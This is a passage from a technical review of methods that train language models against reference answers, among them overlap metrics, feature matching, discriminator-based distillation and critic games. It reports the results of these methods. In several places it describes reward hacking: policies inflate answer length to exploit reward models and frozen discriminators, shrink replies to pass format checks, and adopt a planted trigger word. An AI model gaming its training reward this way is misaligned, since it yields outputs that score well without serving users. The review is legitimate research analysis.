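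An outside comparison favors reward models more strongly. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better (2025)* compares the BLEU-trained models that Chang and colleagues released with models trained using a reward model. On chat and creative writing, the BLEU-trained models averaged 11.6 for Llama and 19.7 for Qwen, while the reward-trained models averaged 24.0 and 30.2. The BLEU-trained Qwen model was ahead on one of the four benchmarks. The reward-trained models also reasoned before replying and trained on different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the reward.

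### Long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, studied prompts whose reference answers averaged 185 words. They compared two overlap scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, with a reward model that does not use a reference and with their own scorer, PrefBERT. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence over all words, so it resembles Jiang and colleagues' formula without the keyword selection. PrefBERT is a small network, trained on 19,000 rated answers, that takes the reference and the reply together as input and predicts a rating from 1 to 5.

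The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The middle columns give the share of answers rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 and by four of the paper's authors, who did not know which model wrote each answer.

| Trained on | GPT-4 | People | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
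| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| Reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

Training on the overlap scores improved answers slightly according to people but made them worse according to GPT-4. On a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, it cut GPT-4's figure from 38.9% to below 9%. The overlap scores also provided a weak training signal. ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 over the whole run, and the answers were often generic. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, the models tended to define each one instead.

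Fine-tuning on the references did worst. Many of them were casual Reddit answers, some probably wrong, and the model learned to sound like them, sometimes replying that it didn't know. A distance objective makes a model worse when the exemplars are worse than the model's own answers.

The reward model failed in a different way. By step 60 the policy was writing the longest answers allowed, and human raters liked them less than the original model's. GPT-4 missed this overoptimization and rated that policy highest of all the trained models. This matters for the other two studies because they relied mostly on language models as judges. Chang and colleagues capped training replies at 512 tokens, which limited how much reward a policy could gain from length. Their reward-model answers were shorter than their BLEU answers on both Qwen models but longer on Llama, averaging 764 tokens against 578.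 In Jiang and colleagues' study, answers grew longer throughout training with the reward model, so their judge may have overrated them.

PrefBERT has the same basic design as BLEURT, the translation metric under which a hotel review scored highly against any reference. Li and colleagues trained for one pass over about 29,500 prompts and did not look for an answer that PrefBERT would score highly regardless of the reference.

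### Short runs and untested exploits

The BLEU and keyword studies measure quality after short training, and neither shows how exploitable its reward is. Chang and colleagues made one pass over 5,000 prompts and list training time among the things they did not fully explore. Their closest test of longer training is the comparison between the 1,000 hardest prompts and all 5,000. With the larger set, the average score fell from 45.3 to 44.6 when BLEU was the reward and rose from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model. The differences are small and the added prompts were easier, so this is only weak evidence that longer training helps less with BLEU.

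Jiang and colleagues trained for one pass over 10,000 prompts. Replies grew longer at first, then became shorter and stabilized. They take this as evidence of robustness, and it does show that the policy was not exploiting length. But they did not continue training until quality fell, or search for bad replies with high scores, such as a reply that uses each of the right keywords in a false claim.

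Rewards built from similar checks have failed in longer runs. In *LIFT (2026)*, a program rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for obeying formatting and wording constraints without checking whether the reply answered the question. The median reply fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that publicly released models trained on such checks satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Jiang and colleagues' style programs are checks of this kind, so the keywords have to keep the reply on topic.

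*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* tests how quickly a model learns to exploit a flaw deliberately added to its reward. The researchers added a bonus to a reward model's score whenever a reply contained the word "absolutely". In a model that replied without reasoning first, 3% of replies contained the word both at the start and at step 40, so a run stopped at step 40 would have shown no sign of the flaw. The share then rose to 19% at step 70 and 95% at step 100.

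## Code and translation: matching the hidden features of reference text

Rewards for overlap with a reference grade each reply separately, so a policy earns the most by always giving the reply most similar to the references. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) grades several replies together. Its method, *energy-based fine-tuning*, makes the average features of the policy's text match those of the reference text. Abbeel and Ng did the same for simulated driving with features such as lanes and distances, while energy-based fine-tuning uses a language model's internal activations.

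The method addresses a weakness that supervised fine-tuning shares with behavioral cloning. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the reference text, but when it generates text, it continues from its own output, where mistakes can build up.

### The loss and the reward

For one context c, such as a programming question or the first half of a program, the loss is

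L(c) = ‖ E[φ(c, ŷ)] − E[φ(c, y)] ‖²

Here ŷ is a continuation generated by the policy, y is a reference continuation, E is an average and φ is the feature map. The total loss is the average of L(c) over contexts.

The feature map φ uses a frozen copy of the model from before training. This copy processes the context and the continuation, and Jelassi and colleagues take its activations at the last token from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. They scale each layer's activation vector to length 1 and join the three vectors into one with thousands of entries.

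Most datasets contain only one continuation per context, so nobody knows the true average over references. Using the single reference in its place adds the variance of the reference features to the loss. The policy can't change that variance, so it doesn't affect training. Even a perfect policy would have a loss above zero, by an unknown amount, so the published losses can rank methods but can't show how close any of them came to a match.

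During training, the policy writes four continuations of each context. The reward for continuation j is

r(j) = 2 φ(ŷ_j)·φ(y) − (2/3) Σ φ(ŷ_j)·φ(ŷ_k), summed over the other three continuations k

The dot product of two feature lists is large when the lists are similar. The first term, the *alignment term*, rewards similarity to the reference. The *diversity term* penalizes similarity to the policy's other continuations. On average, the reward is 2φ(ŷ) · (reference average − policy average), a weighted sum of features much like the worst-case reward in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. When the two averages are equal, this average reward is zero for every continuation.

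### Maximizing similarity and matching a distribution

Suppose 60% of the reference answers to a question are A and 40% are B. Let the features be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so that the dot product is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. The alignment term then averages 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A policy that maximizes this term alone always outputs A, because A scores higher no matter how often the policy already outputs it.

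For each answer, the diversity term subtracts twice the probability that the policy outputs it. If the policy outputs A with probability q, the reward is 1.2 − 2q for A and 0.8 − 2(1 − q) for B.

| Policy's share of A | Alignment alone: A, B | Full reward: A | Full reward: B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 1.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.2, 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
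| 100% | 1.2, 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Training makes the better-paid answer more likely, so the full reward moves the policy to 60% and holds it there.

The better target depends on why the references differ. If A and B are both good translations, matching preserves the variety. If B is a bug that 40% of programmers make, a policy that matches the references perfectly reproduces the bug 40% of the time, and always producing A would be better. The difference matters less under *greedy decoding*, where the model takes the most probable token at each step, because the matching policy then also produces A every time.

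*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the similarity between embeddings of the output and the reference as its main reward, and gives no reward when that similarity is below a threshold. A good paraphrase can score as high as the reference's own wording, but this reward doesn't stop the policy from always choosing the same paraphrase.

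In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) tested matching on categories that a program can count, such as the language in which a model solves a math problem. One of their rewards is a category's target share minus its current share, which is half the full reward in the table. They prove that training on this reward follows the gradient of the squared distance between the two sets of shares. Their model started with a roughly even mix of five languages. Rewarding only correct answers made the model answer mostly in Chinese on one set of math problems and mostly in Spanish on another. Adding the share-based reward kept the mix nearly even.

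The squared distance did worse than three other measures when the target gave two languages no share and the other three a third each. If one of the three wanted languages falls to 1% of samples, the squared-distance reward for it is only 0.32, compared with 32 for a reward based on the KL divergence. None of the rewards can directly restore a category that has disappeared from the samples, and in some runs a wanted category fell below 2%. Controlling the mix also lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone.

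Jelassi and colleagues tried removing their diversity term too. Without it, *cross-entropy* on held-out references, the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimizes, rose during training, and task performance was slightly worse. Their descriptions conflict on whether the feature-matching loss rose or fell in these runs. Mixing in a little ordinary fine-tuning prevented the rise in cross-entropy.

### Whitening with four samples

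Raw activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the most variable directions can dominate the loss. *Whitening* divides the features in each direction by an estimate of their size under the policy. If the estimate is exact, the whitened loss is a lower bound on the chi-squared divergence between references and policy. That divergence is about twice the KL divergence when the two distributions are close. Whitened matching therefore approximates the objective of supervised fine-tuning, but for whole continuations instead of single tokens.

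In practice, the estimate comes from four continuations, while the features have thousands of dimensions. Jelassi and colleagues show that any two different continuations then have a dot product of exactly zero, even if they are lines of code that differ only in a variable name. The diversity term therefore penalizes only exact repeats. A continuation that appears once among the four has no penalty, one that appears twice has a penalty of 1.33, and one that appears four times has a penalty of 2.

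They also rescale the alignment term, which would otherwise be too weak with so few samples. They acknowledge that the resulting reward does not minimize any particular loss. In the example with answers A and B, this reward balances at about 61% instead of 60%, so it still nearly matches the references when answers are short enough to repeat. Longer continuations repeat less often, so the diversity term has less effect.

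### Results on code

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. They cut each example at every eighth token to get many contexts from it, and had the policy write eight tokens from each cut. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing unit tests. The accuracy figures are averages over three benchmarks.

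| Method | Greedy accuracy | Solved within 16 attempts | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.484 | 0.715 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.483 | 0.728 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Unit-test reward | 0.535 | 0.752 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Feature matching | 0.548 | 0.771 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Feature matching clearly beat fine-tuning and did about as well as the unit-test reward, without running any programs. Its small lead over the unit-test reward is not robust. The unit-test reward scored higher on problems in programming languages other than Python (0.531 to 0.524) and, when both methods started from a fine-tuned model, on problems solved in a single sampled attempt (0.529 to 0.508). The table also favors feature matching because it shows each method's best results, and the researchers tried nine combinations of settings for feature matching,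 four for fine-tuning and two for the unit-test reward.

A cross-entropy of 0.207 means that the policy typically gave the next reference token a probability of 81%, compared with 75% after fine-tuning and 46% after training on unit tests. Feature matching's advantage over fine-tuning is surprising, since fine-tuning minimizes this loss directly. Jelassi and colleagues attribute it to the link between whitening and the KL divergence. Their method can also include some supervised loss, but without any it still reached a cross-entropy of about 0.25. However, one pass over the data took about 36 hours with feature matching, in code that they had not yet optimized, compared with half an hour with fine-tuning.

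The high cross-entropy of the unit-test policy is harder to interpret, because a model that solves problems in its own style assigns lower probability to the references without being a worse programmer. The last two columns both measure resemblance to the references, so they favor methods that optimize for it.

The researchers also trained on 40,000 samples of raw Python code, without questions or unit tests. Greedy accuracy over two benchmarks was 0.548 with feature matching and 0.504 with fine-tuning. The two methods had almost the same held-out cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501) and feature-matching loss (0.320 and 0.321), so neither loss accounts for the difference in accuracy.

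### Results on translation

For translation, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B, the data were 100,000 human translations, and each continuation was four tokens long. The reward used for comparison was BLEU. The scores are averages over a standard test set, a set of Reddit comments, and a set of film and television subtitles.

| Method | COMET | BLEU | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
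| Before training | 0.644 | 0.074 | 1.870 | 0.637 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.717 | 0.160 | 1.782 | 0.690 |
| BLEU reward | 0.697 | 0.176 | 2.454 | 0.641 |
| Feature matching | 0.725 | 0.182 | 1.670 | 0.578 |

Feature matching's lead over fine-tuning in COMET came from the Reddit comments, where it scored 0.737 and fine-tuning scored 0.703. On the standard test set, fine-tuning scored slightly higher, 0.747 to 0.740. When training started from a fine-tuned model, the BLEU reward produced the highest BLEU, 0.195.

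In the published examples, the model trained on BLEU often began with a plausible French sentence and then continued with a list of language tags, such as "Português:", each followed by another version of the sentence. Some lists stopped mid-word. The untrained model produced similar lists, and BLEU penalizes surplus words, so the lists look more like a behavior that training failed to remove than a way of exploiting the metric, though nobody tested this.

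The BLEU-trained model also translated "no more available rooms" into French that means "there are more rooms", while the feature-matching model kept the negation. But the feature-matching model made mistakes too, translating "What a way for spring training to end" as a French phrase about the happiness of the end of a preseason campaign. Jelassi and colleagues label this translation as clean and on-task, though the reference doesn't mention happiness.

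Neither experiment included a reward model learned from preferences, and the translation experiment did not use a learned score such as COMET as a reward. The results therefore show that feature matching can compete with unit tests and BLEU, but not how it compares with learned rewards.

Greedy accuracy on HumanEval, one of the coding benchmarks, rose from 0.35 to about 0.49 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.37 to 0.60 for the one with 3 billion, and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the largest, which had 7 billion. In their talk *New fine-tuning of language models*, Lara and Domingo-Enrich report that Microsoft already uses the method internally.

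### Which features matter

Jelassi and colleagues varied the feature network on the coding task. Performance fell most when they removed the whitening or averaged the activations over all tokens instead of taking those at the last token. It fell only modestly when they replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Using a 7-billion-parameter feature network to train the 1.5-billion-parameter policy made little difference.

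The result with random weights weakens the claim, made in the title of the Microsoft talk, that the method matches meaning. A random network has learned nothing about code, but it still gives different texts different activations. Much of the benefit may come from telling continuations apart, or from training the policy on its own text, rather than from anything the feature network has learned. That would also explain why a more capable feature network didn't help.

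### Can a policy match the features and still be wrong?

Jelassi and colleagues say that if the features are rich enough, a policy can't satisfy the loss by matching some statistics while differing elsewhere. They define "rich enough" to mean that equal average features imply equal distributions, which makes the claim true by definition. They only hypothesize that their own features come close to meeting this condition.

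Their features can't fully meet the condition. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^40 possible eight-token continuations, and a distribution assigns each one a probability. The feature averages fix only a few thousand combinations of those probabilities. A language model gives every continuation a nonzero probability, so infinitely many other distributions have the same averages. The features in the example with A and B do meet the condition, but they need one number for every possible answer.

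Matching features could go wrong, for example, when a program has to repeat a step five times and the features are the first and last values of its counter.

| | Counter runs | Average first value | Average last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0 to 4 half the time, 1 to 5 half the time | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Policy | 0 to 5 half the time, 1 to 4 half the time | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Every reference repeats the step five times. The policy's programs repeat it four or six times, so all of them are wrong. The loss is still zero, as is the average reward for every continuation, so further training would not correct the policy.

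Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't help here because it covers only weighted sums of the features. The number of repetitions is such a sum, and it averages five in both rows, but correctness isn't one, because one repetition too many doesn't make up for one too few. Adding the product of the two values as a third feature would reveal the error, since the product averages 2.5 for the references and 2 for the policy. Real activations probably capture many such combinations, but nobody has shown that they capture whether a program works.

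Scaling each feature vector to length 1 gives some protection against errors cancelling out, because an average of such vectors has length 1 only if they are all identical. Where the references always continue in the same way, a loss of zero therefore requires every continuation by the policy to have the same features as the reference. Errors can cancel out only where the references vary, and many eight-token stretches of code probably have few reasonable continuations.

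The short continuations are a more practical weakness. A program that calls a function and never defines it may look fine for the first eight tokens. Each continuation also starts from reference text, so the policy is never trained to recover from a mistake it made 100 tokens earlier, even though the method was motivated by this kind of drift. Jelassi and colleagues did, however, also find a lower feature-matching loss on longer continuations. They write that this advantage grows with length, while the project page for *Matching Features, Not Tokens* describes it as larger near eight tokens.

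Two passes over the data are also a mild test of optimization. On raw code, both losses kept falling after benchmark accuracy had leveled off. One would expect accuracy to level off without declining under a distance objective, but the researchers did not train much longer or search for bad programs with good features.

### Matching more than the averages

A follow-up, *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026), compares whole distributions of features. It uses models that start from masked or noisy text and fill in many tokens at once. The similarity of two feature lists is exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The loss is the average similarity within the policy's outputs, plus the average within the references, minus twice the average between the two groups.

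In the counter example with σ = 1, this loss is 0.155 instead of zero. The similarity is 0.37 between two different references and between the policy's two programs, and 0.61 between a reference and one of the policy's programs. The average similarity, including each program's similarity of 1 to itself, is 0.684 within each group and 0.607 between them.

With this measure, a loss of zero means the features have identical distributions, not just identical averages. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove the texts have identical distributions, because the loss compares features at individual token positions. On grade-school math problems, the new loss gave better accuracy than matching averages did for the same amount of computing. The gain was larger for models that produce tokens directly than for models that produce lists of numbers and convert them into text.

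They also removed the part of the loss that penalizes similarity among the policy's own outputs, leaving only the part that rewards similarity to the references. Accuracy fell for the models that produce tokens, and the others quickly collapsed. This supports the lesson of the A and B example more directly than the whitening experiments do. In those experiments, the diversity term affected only exact repeats.

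Finally, they trained a 16-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, which took 19 minutes on eight GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.9% on one coding benchmark and from 79.2% to 83.0% on another. The reference answers came from another model, LLaDA-2.0-mini, which scores 84.2% and 80.6% on the same benchmarks. The trained model therefore did better than LLaDA-2.0-mini, although the margins are small and LLaDA-2.0-mini's scores come from an earlier paper.

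## Imitating a teacher's answers: a frozen judge and a retrained one

Energy-based fine-tuning compares texts with a fixed feature network, whereas a discriminator keeps learning which differences to measure. Ho and Ermon used a discriminator to teach simulated bodies to walk, and in late 2025 several groups applied the idea to language models. One group also trained a discriminator, froze it and used it as an ordinary reward model, which allows an unusually direct comparison between distance to exemplars and a learned reward.

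In *distillation*, a small model (the student) learns from the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Companies that sell access to their best models usually provide only the text, not the probabilities behind it, so the teacher's answers serve as exemplars. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning on those answers.

### Training a student against a discriminator

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their method, *generative adversarial distillation* (GAD), trains a discriminator that starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which gives each answer a single score. The discriminator trains with the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, but the teacher's answer always counts as the preferred one. Nobody compares the two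 answers, so the discriminator is trained to score the student's answer lower even when it is better.

The student is trained toward the opposite goal. It writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from their scores through GRPO, the algorithm used in the BLEU experiments. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher than the student's, the discriminator's loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the loss rises to 0.69, the value for a random guess, and the discriminator can lower it only by finding another difference between the answers.

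Before adversarial training, both networks warm up for one pass over the data. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The adversarial training then lasts two passes.

### Scores against supervised fine-tuning

GPT-4o evaluated the students by writing its own answer to each test prompt, then grading both its answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's grade divided by the sum of the two grades, times 100, so 50 means equal grades. When both grades are about 8, one point in the score corresponds to about a third of a point in the student's grade.

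| Student | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | Tokens per answer, fine-tuning | Tokens per answer, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

The teacher scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning changed the students' average score by between −0.4 and +0.8 points, while GAD raised it by 1.5 to 2.3. The fine-tuned 14B student shared more word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, which suggests it copied the teacher's phrases more than its quality. Human raters also favored GAD, whose answers won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in nearly all comparisons.

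Warming up both the student and the discriminator improved the results. Skipping the student's warmup lowered the 7B model's score from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could recognize the student's early answers too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warmup lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below the score from fine-tuning. Using a discriminator larger than the student didn't help.

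These scores may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o was instructed to consider level of detail, and GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. The largest student scored higher than its teacher on all four sets of prompts, which a perfect imitator would not do, perhaps partly because its answers were longer. Chi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length, so the table doesn't show how long answers may have become at other checkpoints.

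The advantage persists under other judges, though its size varies. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, retrained two of the students and had three other language models grade them. GAD beat fine-tuning on average in all six combinations of student and judge, by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

### Freezing the discriminator

For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the student for one pass, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student to maximize the discriminator's score.

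With a frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the score after about 300 steps by writing very long answers. These reached 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average and close to the 1,536-token limit. When the discriminator kept training, the student's answers showed no such runaway growth. Chi and colleagues describe that run as stable for thousands of steps, though their settings imply only about 1,600 steps after the warmup.

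The frozen discriminator failed much as frozen reward models had in some Atari games.

### A critic that can call a tie

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied adversarial training to reasoning tasks. In their method, RARO, a language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it receives the question, an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or outputs "tie".

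On the math tasks, the critic gets 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for a mistake. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic therefore does best to call a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. When the two answers are equally good, a tie reliably gives the policy 0.6, whereas forcing the critic to guess would give it 1 or 0 at random. In one run, the critic ended up calling ties about 70% of the time.

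RARO also stores all the policy's past answers in a *replay buffer*. Half of the pairs used to train the critic come from the buffer, and the other half are new.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, with GPT-5's solutions as exemplars. DeepMath is a collection of varied math problems. The poetry task uses about 40,000 published poems, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. The math figures are accuracies, and the poetry figures are the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

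| Task and model size | Before | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that came from training with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. On DeepMath, it achieved 55% to 60%. Countdown is the easier task for a critic, since checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic. The DeepMath exemplars are final results without reasoning, so a critic that called a tie whenever the model's result matched the exemplar's would be close to a verifier. A critic can't use that shortcut on poetry, but RARO still did about four times as well as fine-tuning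 there, at least according to GPT-5.

After training, the critic also raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4% by choosing among 16 of its answers in a knockout tournament. RARO's main drawback was that it needed more training steps than training with the verifier, and each step took 15% to 32% longer.

Removing any part of the method lowered accuracy for the smallest DeepMath model. It fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties and to 36.9% when the critic graded each answer by itself. Without the replay buffer it fell to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning. In that run, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues think the policy was cycling through tricks, returning to each after the critic had stopped training on examples of it. Eventually the critic called everything a tie, and learning stopped. The critic was retrained throughout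 that run, so retraining alone does not prevent exploits.

The buffer did not always keep training steady either. On poetry, the two rewards and the quality of the poems fluctuated during training, although quality improved overall.

### Scores that depend on the student's latest answers

Ma and colleagues explain this instability by deriving what an ideal discriminator's score measures. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the opposite. A pair with one answer from each is informative only when the answers differ. The teacher gives A and the student B in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When the answers differ, the odds that A is the teacher's are therefore 16 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A scores log 16 ≈ 2.8 points more than B.

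In general, the ideal score of an answer is

log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The score thus changes whenever the student does:

| Student's share of A | A's lead over B in score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −1.6 |

This makes the discriminator a distance objective, since the reward disappears when the student matches the teacher and reverses when the student goes too far. But the discriminator must estimate the ratio from a limited sample of recent answers. Suppose a student that used to invent facts starts refusing to answer instead. Invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, so its scores for them can drift, even though the student could easily start inventing facts again.

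Ma and colleagues therefore draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps. If the recent students in the example gave A half the time, A's lead at the start is 2.0 instead of 2.8, so the reward depends less on the latest batch. The drawback is a bias toward outdated students. Once the student reaches 80%, the same pool would still put A ahead by 0.8, pushing the student to give A more often than the teacher does. Keeping the pool short limits this bias because new answers soon replace old ones. RARO's buffer holds every past answer, so it protects better against tricks the student used earlier in training but may be more biased.

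In one run of 748 updates, the standard discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. With the pool, accuracy fell below 50% once, to 46%. The pool also raised the students' average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, about as much as GAD improved on fine-tuning. The pool helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though Ma and colleagues caution that these are not independent tests.

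The discriminator's average accuracy was about 90% with or without the pool, whereas a perfect imitator would bring it down to 50%. These students were therefore still easy to distinguish from their teacher, even though graders gave some of them marks similar to the teacher's. The experiments don't show what happens when a student gets close to a perfect match.

### Rewards that flatten within a group

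GRPO ranks the student's eight answers against one another, but the discriminator's loss compares each only with the teacher's answer. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that this mismatch can make the ranking unreliable. They prove that, for a given average score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

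If the teacher's answer scores 2, two student answers that both score 0 give an average loss of 0.127, while answers that score 1 and −1 give 0.181. Equal scores give a lower loss, although unequal ones may contain useful information about which answer is better.

GRPO then divides the score differences by the group's spread. Eight scores within 0.01 of one another therefore produce as strong an update as eight scores spread over several points, even if the small differences are noise. In GAD training, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread, and this share hardly changed over 1,500 steps. For a smaller student, doubling the answers per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

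To correct this, Cui and colleagues add an optimal transport term to the discriminator's loss. This term pulls each group's sorted scores toward the spacing of a bell curve. They also raise the standardized scores to the power 1.5, which widens the larger differences before GRPO uses them. After these changes, fewer than 2% of groups had nearly equal scores, and in each of those the student had written the same answer eight times.

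With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, the 3B student scored 50.2, compared with 48.4 for GAD and 47.1 for fine-tuning. Its answers averaged 328 tokens, almost the same as the teacher's. Retraining the discriminator therefore doesn't have to produce the longer answers seen under GAD. On 500 math problems, a 1.5B student scored 46.4% before distillation, 39.8% after fine-tuning, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% with the corrected rewards. GAD had raised this student's chat scores despite slightly lowering its math accuracy.

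Flat scores can also be correct. By Ma and colleagues' formula, a student that matches its teacher should get the same score for every answer, and forcing those scores apart would reward noise. This correction probably helps because the students are still far from matching their teachers.

### Learning the expert's style

An up-to-date discriminator with well-spread scores can still measure the wrong thing. In the robot-arm experiments, discriminators learned to recognize irrelevant blocks, and in text they can learn to recognize the expert's style.

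Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on grade-school math problems with human-written solutions. Their 3B model solved 31% of the problems when the discriminator learned only to separate the expert's solutions from the policy's. It solved 56% when the researchers labeled as good any policy solution that reached the expert's final answer.

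The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. It reached 0.54 when the bad examples also included expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors, and the correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The discriminator can't rely on style to identify these corrupted solutions, because they still read like the expert's.

Their method already uses replay buffers and updates the discriminator three times for each policy update, so frequent retraining was not enough to remove the bias toward style. The new labels, though, contain much of the information a verifier would use, because the expert's final answers are correct. With them, a 7B model reached 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for a real verifier and 70.1% for fine-tuning.

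Fanconi and colleagues also warn that the learned reward can rise, or the discriminator's accuracy can fall toward 50%, without any lasting improvement on the task. On the training curves alone, either change would look like successful imitation. This mismatch was more common when the discriminator scored every token rather than the whole solution. In the worst case, a 7B model trained on token-level scores solved only 38.4% of the problems.

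### What the frozen test isolates

In Chi and colleagues' comparison, the frozen and retrained discriminators learned from the same teacher's answers, and neither used human judgments. So labeling mistakes and odd human preferences, which contributed to the failures in Atari, cannot explain why the frozen one failed. The main difference was whether the discriminator kept training on the student's new answers.

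Ma and colleagues' formula shows how this difference could be enough, even for a discriminator that starts out perfect. If the score is frozen when the student gives A 20% of the time, the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is 4 for A and ¼ for B. As described for DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β). Here, that factor equals the ratio raised to the power 1/β.

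| β | Student's share of A after training on the frozen score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% |

The student matches the teacher at β = 1 and overshoots with any weaker penalty. Chi and colleagues used a KL weight of only 0.001. GRPO rescales the rewards, so this weight is not directly comparable with β, but it is unlikely to have prevented overshooting. A retrained discriminator does not require this tuning, because A's advantage disappears at 80%.

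The same reasoning could explain the growth in length. Fine-tuned students' answers averaged about 320 tokens and the teacher's 329. If both lengths followed bell curves with the same spread, the log ratio would rise in a straight line with length, so a 1,300-token answer would score far above a typical answer by the teacher. This is the straight-line reward from the toy example, but learned from exemplars. Nobody checked whether the frozen discriminator had learned this. Retraining should reverse the slope once the student's answers become longer than the teacher's, but GAD's answers stayed longer, so in practice the correction was incomplete.

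The comparison suggests that a score learned entirely from exemplars can be exploited like any other learned reward once it is frozen. But the retrained discriminator also trained on answers from many versions of the student, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of updating the discriminator from the effect of training it on varied answers. Freezing a discriminator at the end of a GAD run and using it to train a new student would help to separate these effects. The closest existing evidence comes from Atari, where frozen reward models had trained on clips from whole runs and new agents still exploited some of the models.

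## Combining a reward with closeness to exemplars

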